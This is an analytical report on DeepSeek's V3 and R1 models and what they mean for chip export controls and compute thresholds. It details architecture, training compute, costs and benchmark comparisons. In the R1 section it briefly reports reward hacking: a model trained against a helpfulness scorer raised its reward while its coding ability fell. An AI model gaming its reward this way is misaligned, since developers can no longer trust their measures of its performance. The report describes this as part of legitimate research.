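# The DeepSeek episode of early 2025 as a test of compute-centric AI policy

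## The assumptions behind chip controls and compute thresholds

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 and January 2025, it released two models, V3 and R1, that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, a small sum by the industry's standards. On January 27, 2025, shares of Nvidia, the US company whose chips most AI developers use, fell about 17 percent.

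The releases also cast doubt on two government policies. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have also adopted compute thresholds, which place legal duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation. Both policies assume that computing power, or "compute", is important to AI. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, DeepSeek's success encouraged people who thought that efficient models had overturned a core assumption of the chip controls, that a company needs large amounts of the newest hardware to compete at the frontier of AI (the most capable models of the day). Rhodium Group disagreed with them. The "core assumption" combines several claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

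### Compute, scaling laws and algorithmic progress

A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI, a US company, released in 2023. It reports that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies spending more on more chips.

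Scaling laws gave companies a reason to train models with more compute. A scaling law is an empirical pattern in which a model's performance improves predictably as training compute, data and model size grow. For a language model, performance here usually means the error in predicting the next word of a text, which falls smoothly. Skill at a particular task, such as arithmetic, may improve suddenly or late, and Sastry and colleagues warn that scaling laws do not always predict it reliably. A developer that uses ten times as much compute can therefore expect a better model without knowing exactly what it will be able to do.

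Compute is also not the only thing that improves. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine it with the falling price of hardware in a simple formula:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute. The function fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, p. Both functions rise over time, so a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Training a program to label 93 percent of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match its performance for a tenth of the price.

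Pilz and colleagues argue that efficiency gains have two effects. They let more developers reach a given capability (the access effect), and they let the developers with the most compute reach higher capability (the performance effect). Tucker and colleagues had already described both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where a better method needs less data for a given result and gets a better result from a given amount of data.

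An example shows how the access effect and the performance effect occur together. Suppose that a model of a certain quality takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that this costs $90 million. A large developer can afford this, but a small one with $5 million cannot. Over the next two years, better methods cut the compute needed for that quality threefold each year, or ninefold in all, and better chips double the number of operations per dollar. The same model now takes 10²⁴ FLOP and costs $5 million, so the small developer can train it, which is the access effect. Meanwhile, the large developer's $90 million now buys 18 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and better methods make each operation nine times as effective. Its new model is as good as one that would have taken 162 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, which is the performance effect. The small developer can now match the large one's earlier model, but the large one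 still has 18 times as much compute. The budgets are invented, but the rates are realistic. The threefold yearly gain is an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that appears in a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap. The gap narrows when a developer publishes its model's parameters, because this gives the capability to people who could never have paid for the training. It also narrows on tasks that have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and near such a ceiling more compute gives the leader almost no improvement while followers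 keep catching up. How long a leader stays ahead therefore depends partly on how far the useful tasks are from their ceilings, which the formula does not measure.

### The case for governing compute

In February 2024, Sastry and 18 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made the fullest case for compute-based policy before DeepSeek's releases. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and the group argued that compute is the input governments can control. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them almost for free. Chips are physical objects, and a chip that one company is using is not available to another. Large data centers draw enough power to be hard to hide, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and a handful of companies control key steps in chip production.

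Three weeks before the first chip rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The rule's official aims were mostly military. The press release that announced it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), mentions weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making and logistics, autonomous military systems, and human rights abuses. It does not list stopping Chinese companies from building good chatbots as an aim, so people who later asked whether the controls had "failed" were often judging them against a goal the government had not quite stated.

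Sastry and colleagues described the chip controls as an example of compute governance without endorsing them, and they acknowledged the limits of governing compute. It works best when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using it requires a large data center. Algorithmic progress was weakening the first condition, cheaper chips the second, and research on splitting a training run across several sites the third. They concluded that a given level of AI performance would become somewhat less governable each year. So by early 2024 the leading advocates of compute governance had already described the trend that many people thought DeepSeek revealed a year later.

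### Four assumptions

The policies, and the investments that went with them, relied on these claims:

1. Frontier capability needs frontier-scale compute.
2. Denying a rival chips slows it down.
3. Training compute picks out the models that need oversight.
4. Demand for AI chips will keep growing.

Assumption 1 is about the best models at a given date. Sastry and colleagues expected the compute needed for a fixed capability, such as GPT-4's, to fall, and the compute needed for the frontier to rise. A new model that matches an older one with much less compute is therefore what they predicted. It would count against the assumption if a developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute matched their newest models for several generations, or if the leaders multiplied their compute and gained little. The comparison also has to cover research compute, meaning all the compute a company uses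 to develop models, including experiments and models it never releases. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, a commentary from January 2025, suggest that a company may need many chips to find out how to train with few. If so, one training run that used little compute is weak evidence about how much compute a company needs.

Assumption 2 is harder to test because it compares a rival's progress with the progress it would have made with more chips, which nobody can observe. Continued progress in China does not refute it. CSIS, which supports the controls, holds that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. It would count against the assumption if Chinese companies demonstrably had far fewer chips than their American competitors for years, yet fell no further behind in either the quality of their models or the number of people they could serve. Heim and Huang argue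 that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, since AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run models for users. They add that the effect is delayed, because in early 2025 Chinese companies were still using data centers from before the restrictions. The assumption could also hold for a few years but not for twenty. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying chips encourages smuggling and gives China a stronger incentive to build its own chip industry.

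*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a more modest case for assumption 3 than critics tend to suppose. It defends training compute as an initial filter, because compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Regulators would then examine the models that the filter catches and decide what precautions make sense. The paper also calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. A model far below the threshold with the dangerous capabilities of models above it would be evidence against the assumption, and cases of this general kind existed before DeepSeek. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at that task with less than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. That is one reason the US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly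 on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the 10²⁶ operations it set for most models.

A compute threshold can become outdated even if training compute is still a useful measure. In the example above, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP set at the start would have caught the large developer's first model. Two years later, it would have missed the small developer's equally good model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing thresholds at least once a year for this reason. Training compute still works as a filter if the regulator can fix the problem by lowering the threshold, but not if the threshold would have to drop so far that it caught hundreds of harmless models.

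Investors made Assumption 4. Nvidia's share price depended on it, but no chip control or threshold does. In January 2025, many people nevertheless treated the share price as evidence about the policies too. A sustained fall in purchases of AI chips while models kept getting cheaper would be evidence against the assumption. A fall in share prices shows only that investors have changed their expectations. Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, predicted that demand would rise. In a passage that CSIS quotes, he says that companies put their efficiency gains entirely into training smarter models. Anthropic buys a lot of compute, so Amodei was well placed to know what such companies intended, but less well placed to know whether customers would keep paying for it.

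### How one assumption can fail without the others

If Chinese companies got all the chips they wanted through gaps in the rules or through smugglers, the controls would have failed to slow them, but frontier models might still need enormous amounts of compute. CSIS makes roughly this distinction about DeepSeek, finding some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, and none in the claim that developers can do without huge numbers of advanced chips. A rule that lets the chips through does not test assumption 2, because it has not kept any chips from the rival.

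If a modest training budget were enough for a frontier model, assumption 1 would be false, but chips would still determine how many people could use the model and how much work it could do. A country short of chips would be slower to adopt AI in its factories and army, and companies elsewhere might buy more chips to serve more users. Assumptions 2 and 4 could therefore still hold.

Thresholds can fail even if the frontier stays expensive. Sastry and colleagues themselves pointed out that much depends on whether danger is relative or absolute. If the greatest risks always come from the most capable models, a threshold that moves up with the frontier will cover them. But if the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a pathogen, the access effect brings that level within reach of more developers every year, whatever the leaders are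 doing. Pilz and colleagues accept this and see oversight of the largest developers as a way to give governments time to learn what is coming and prepare defenses.

Assumption 4 could fail for ordinary commercial reasons, if companies bought more chips than their customers would pay for. That would be little evidence of what it takes to train a frontier model. However, the four assumptions are not fully independent. Assumptions 1 and 3 both require compute to track capability, and both would fail if the two became entirely unrelated.

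### Timeline to January 27, 2025

- **October 7, 2022.** The US Commerce Department announces its first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China. The chip rule, which takes effect on October 21, covers chips that exceed limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower interconnects.
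- **October 17, 2023.** The department closes that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announces that interconnect speed no longer counts and that a chip now needs a license if it exceeds either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on "performance density". The chip rule takes effect on November 16.
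- **December 26, 2024.** DeepSeek (2024) announces V3 and makes the model and its technical paper public.
- **January 13, 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Framework, which would extend chip licensing to most of the world.
- **January 20, 2025.** On the day of President Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek (2025) releases R1 and describes its performance as on par with o1, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning. Anyone may download R1 and use it commercially.
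- **January 27, 2025.** DeepSeek's app has overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. US technology shares fall sharply, and the S&P 500 index loses 1.5 percent, according to Choe, in *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*, an Associated Press report from that day.

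## What DeepSeek's own papers report

DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) along with V3, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described R1 in *DeepSeek-R1*. In September 2025 *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a supplement that gives R1's training cost. According to these papers, DeepSeek saved money because V3 needs relatively few operations for each piece of text and because DeepSeek's engineers made each operation cheap. In Pilz and colleagues' formula, needing fewer operations improves fₐ, which converts operations into performance, and cheaper operations improve fₕ, which converts dollars into operations.

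### Fewer operations: mixture of experts

V3 is a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens (words or parts of words). Each token passes through 61 layers in turn. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. V3 is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only a small part of the model's parameters, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them for every token. In 58 of the 61 layers, DeepSeek divided the feed-forward part into 257 small networks, called experts. Every token uses one shared expert, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token.

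The router gives each expert a score for how well it matches the token, takes the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

h = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

Here u is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token, S is the shared expert, and E₁ to E₈ are the eight chosen experts. The weights g₁ to g₈ come from the scores and add up to 1.

Each expert has 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 parameters, or about 44 million. The 256 selectable experts in each of 58 layers therefore hold about 654 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, or about 23 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts that every token passes through bring the total per token to 37 billion, about one-eighteenth of the model.

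The experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to the score the router uses to choose each expert. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, using the correction in place of the penalty raised the result on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2. Most of the other results improved.

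V3 used about one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token, but a dense model with all 671 billion would probably be better than V3, so it is fairer to compare V3's training compute with that of a dense model of similar quality. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper about hardware, puts training at about 250 billion operations per token for V3, 394 billion for Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 2,448 billion for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. V3 beat Qwen2.5 on most of DeepSeek's tests, although it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Multiplying operations per token by tokens shows that V3 took about half as much compute as Qwen2.5, a substantial saving but much less than eighteenfold.

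DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of just the next one. This added some computation per token but was meant to help the model learn more from the same text. In a test on a model about the same size as the one above, the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while the MMLU score again fell slightly.

### Less memory: latent attention

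When a language model writes, the attention part of each layer needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Chips store these numbers to avoid recalculating them for each new token. In a long conversation this store becomes large, and reading it can take longer than the calculations that use it.

V3 runs 128 attention calculations in parallel in each layer, and each would normally need a key and a value of 128 numbers each, or 32,768 numbers per token per layer in total. Multi-head latent attention instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position, and the model recovers what it needs from these. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, that comes to 576 × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes per token. Zhao and colleagues give 327,680 bytes for Qwen2.5 72B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 would need about 7 gigabytes and Qwen2.5 about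 33.

Latent attention did little to reduce the cost of training V3. DeepSeek adopted it to make the model cheaper to run for users. It saves memory, but Epoch AI points out that it increases the number of operations attention takes while the model generates text. It became more useful when DeepSeek trained R1, because that required the model to generate millions of long answers.

### Cheaper operations: 8-bit numbers and the H800's links

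Developers commonly train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. The number of operations stays the same, so this reduces the chip hours and the cost but not the figure for training compute.

8-bit numbers are imprecise and cover a narrow range. DeepSeek's format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, so rounding can change a value by about 6 percent. Software usually fits a table of numbers into the range by multiplying them all by one factor, but a single very large value can make that factor so small that the small values round to zero. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an extreme value affects only its own group or block.

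The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, which led to errors of nearly 2 percent in one of DeepSeek's tests. The engineers therefore moved the running totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. When they tried the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training.

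The chips also have to exchange data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight, with fast NVLink connections within each server and a slower InfiniBand network between servers. Nvidia had cut the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the American rules. Slow links delay a mixture of experts more than a dense model. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back. Communication took about as long as calculation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so chips that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

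DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets the chips calculate on one batch of text while the data for another batch is in transit. The engineers also restricted the router so that a token's eight experts are in at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, so it makes at most four crossings instead of up to eight. Within each server, NVLink passes it to the right chips.

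These solutions took processing capacity away from training. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 percent, to manage the traffic, and its engineers asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job. The engineers evidently thought that the chip controls made some difference. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand.

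### V3's training compute and its cost

A standard rule gives the training compute. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token gives a slightly higher total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, probably because the simple rule leaves out part of the attention calculation. By either estimate, training V3 took less than a fifth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Sastry and colleagues use for GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier.

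DeepSeek calculates the cost of training V3 from chip hours. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800 hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, so all 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours, a little under two months. Training V3 to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and turning it into a chat assistant took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 per hour. DeepSeek measured the hours but assumed the $2 rental price, which it does not present as what the company actually paid.

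In the same paragraph of the technical report, DeepSeek states that the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", so it is not the full cost of developing V3. An ablation experiment trains a model with and without some component to see what difference it makes. The tests of load balancing and two-token prediction described above are examples, and they involved four training runs of a model with about 21 billion active parameters, on 540 or 578 billion tokens each. By the same rule as before, these four runs took about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 9 percent of the compute used in the final training run. DeepSeek also reports several other experiments.

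In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models that do not reason at length before answering. V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, against 87.2 for GPT-4o and 88.3 for Claude. It was well ahead on the math test MATH-500, scoring 90.2 against 74.6 for GPT-4o and 78.3 for Claude. Claude was better than V3 at fixing bugs in real software (50.8 to 42.0), and GPT-4o was better than V3 at recalling facts (38.2 to 24.9).

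V3 got some of its skill at math from R1 through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek trained V3 on solutions written by an internal version of R1. The same method raised an older DeepSeek model's MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and made its answers about twice as long. The 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for the last stage of V3's training almost certainly do not include the training of that internal R1.

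### How DeepSeek made R1 from V3

R1 is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It has the same architecture as V3. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, which is V3 before its training as a chat assistant. The company gave the model problems, scored its answers, and adjusted its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A program scores answers to reasoning problems by fixed rules. The *Nature* version lists about 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. A math answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Code must pass a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning between set markers, but the content of the reasoning does not affect the score. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program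 could not easily check them.

Many developers use a second AI model to score answers, but DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning problems because of reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to produce answers that the scoring model rates highly but that are not good. DeepSeek saw this happen when it used a scoring model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

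To turn scores into training, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from its own earlier work. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the software compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ, called the advantage, more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that only correctness counts. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The right answers have the larger effect because they are rarer. If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already solves some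 problems some of the time, which is one reason R1 depended on V3.

Two further terms keep the training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. The other penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The most common alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. When DeepSeek compared the methods on a small model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's benefit was mainly these savings.

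DeepSeek first applied this method directly to V3-Base and called the result R1-Zero. Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised the share to 86.7 percent. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake", which often mark a check or a correction, became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not given the model examples of this behavior during reinforcement learning.

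DeepSeek acknowledges, however, that V3-Base's web data contained many examples of mathematical reasoning and a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pre-training. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out reasoning without human demonstrations at that stage of training, but weaker evidence that a model could learn to reason this way without having seen such examples in pre-training.

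R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed Chinese and English, and did poorly at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in four further stages:

1. It collected correct answers from R1-Zero, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples. The result was the intermediate model Dev1.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and got Dev2.
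3. It had the model from this stage write many answers and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base again on the whole set to get Dev3.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long. Scoring models for helpfulness and safety took part only in the final 400 steps, to limit reward hacking.

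Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 (math, % correct) | Codeforces (programming, rating) | IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, % preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

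R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 at AIME problems and better on a Chinese math olympiad and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The later stages mostly made the model more useful to ordinary users and better at programming. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from stage 3 to train and release six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The *Nature* version puts the cost of this work at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip hours at $2 per hour. R1-Zero took about 101,000 of those hours (198 hours on 512 H800s), the later training of R1 took 41,000 (about 80 hours on the same number of chips), and preparing the examples took 5,000. Before DeepSeek published its cost figure, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million.

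The $294,000 covers only the step from V3-Base to R1. Adding V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips. Turning V3-Base into a reasoning model took only about 5 percent of the chip hours used to train V3.

### R1 against OpenAI's o1

The abstract of the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1's performance as comparable to OpenAI's o1 "on reasoning tasks". DeepSeek compared the models on these tests:

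| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (math) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 91.8 | 90.8 |
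| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 and o1 each led on five tests, but R1's leads were all small and some of o1's were larger. R1 matched o1 in math and contest programming, where a program can check the answers and where DeepSeek had concentrated its reinforcement learning. It was clearly behind at recalling facts and editing code. The abstract's claim is therefore fair for most of the reasoning tests, but it does not support the claim that R1 had caught up with o1 in general.

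The comparison also has technical weaknesses. DeepSeek used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China, and the two companies may have run the tests differently. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 points is less than one problem. The contest also took place before the July 2024 cutoff of V3's training data. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it concedes that this cannot catch paraphrases and that older tests may have leaked into the data.

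Some outside evidence supported the result. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in a ranking there that adjusts for the style of the answers.

### What outsiders can check

Both models are public, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that researchers were applying R1's training methods to other models, and quoted one who found the evidence for pure reinforcement learning "fairly clear" by then.

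V3's size is easy to verify from its published configuration file, which lists the layers, the experts and their dimensions. Epoch AI used the file to confirm that the selectable experts hold roughly 650 billion parameters. The file also includes the number of experts each token uses, so anyone can calculate the 37 billion active parameters.

In the calculation of V3's training compute, outsiders can confirm the 37 billion active parameters but have to rely on DeepSeek for the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens takes up as much space as the same model trained on 14.8 trillion. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the training compute would be 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

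The chip hours also come from DeepSeek alone, but they can be checked for consistency with the other figures. To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip hours, each chip would have to average about 340 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI put this at about 23 percent of the H800's maximum, and the true share is probably lower, because Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the chip than the one DeepSeek describes. DeepSeek's figures therefore don't imply an implausibly high chip speed. But the calculation covers only the final training run, and the published parameters don't include the number of experiments and failed runs that may have come before it.

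## What the $5.6 million figure leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is the rental price of the chip hours used in V3's final training run. Outside estimates support that figure for the run, but they put the company's total spending at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. People who read the figure as the full cost of building a frontier model were probably mistaken, and so were those who thought it too low to be true.

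### Checking the cost of the training runs

In January 2025, Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and considered the reported cost, if anything, high for a model with V3's design. It attributed the chips' low average speed, 23 percent of the maximum, to the traffic between experts. Each token is represented by 7,168 two-byte numbers, which have to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10²⁰ bytes. Sending all of this over the slower network, at 50 gigabytes per second for each of the 2,048 chips, would take about 11 days. The experts' outputs also have to travel back, and the step that adjusts the parameters repeats the traffic. Without DeepSeek's countermeasures, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of the run.

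DeepSeek had not yet published the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI estimated the compute for R1-Zero, the first and largest part of that work, by multiplying six quantities:

FLOP = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × operations per parameter per token

The graphs in DeepSeek's January paper showed about 8,000 steps and an average of roughly 4,000 tokens per answer. V3 has 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI allowed eight operations per parameter for each token. Four were for writing the token, twice the usual number because V3's attention takes many operations on long texts, and four were for learning from it. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI took 1,024 and 64 from an earlier DeepSeek project:

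8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 × 10⁹ × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

At V3's cost per operation, this comes to about $1 million. Epoch AI checked the result against DeepSeek's own prices. DeepSeek sold V3's output at $1.10 per million tokens, or $0.30 with a discount, so generating the roughly 2 trillion training tokens implied by these assumptions should have cost between $600,000 and $2.2 million. R1 also needed a second round of reinforcement learning, which might have doubled the total. Epoch AI still kept $1 million as its estimate for all of R1's training, because its assumed number of answers per step was the largest uncertainty and could easily have been twice the true number.

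Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers per training step for R1-Zero, which was 128 times too many. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers. With that figure, the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek reports, and Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, training R1-Zero took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate. Longer answers cannot make up the difference, because DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens for most of the run.

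Epoch AI's dollar estimate of $1 million was much closer. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip hours, or about $200,000 at $2 per hour, a fifth of that estimate. If both the compute and the chip hours are right, the chips averaged about 1 percent of their peak speed, or a few percent if the answers were much longer than 4,000 tokens. Epoch AI had dismissed even 5 percent as unrealistic. Its dollar estimate came this close partly by luck, because it assumed far too many answers, which raised the estimate, and far too much speed, which lowered it. Epoch AI was still correct that R1's reinforcement learning cost much less than V3's training.

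### Estimates for the whole company

On January 31, 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell, the research firm SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates*. In it, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared the $6 million to one item in a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

These figures depend on how many chips DeepSeek had. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a later version for China. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, so the other 30,000 or so were presumably H20s. They also describe DeepSeek as having many H20s on order. Spending $1.6 billion on 50,000 chips works out to $32,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, the 20,000 H800s and H100s alone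 would cost $640 million. Patel and colleagues were more confident in a lower estimate, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

Other counts used different units, so the figure of 50,000 has referred to three quite different amounts of computing power. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an essay written soon after V3's release, cites estimates of 20,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk and 50,000 from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, both in "A100 equivalents". The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H800's speed in 16-bit calculation, so 50,000 A100 equivalents would be only about 16,000 H800s. Some people credited DeepSeek with 50,000 H100s, a claim that Patel and colleagues rejected.

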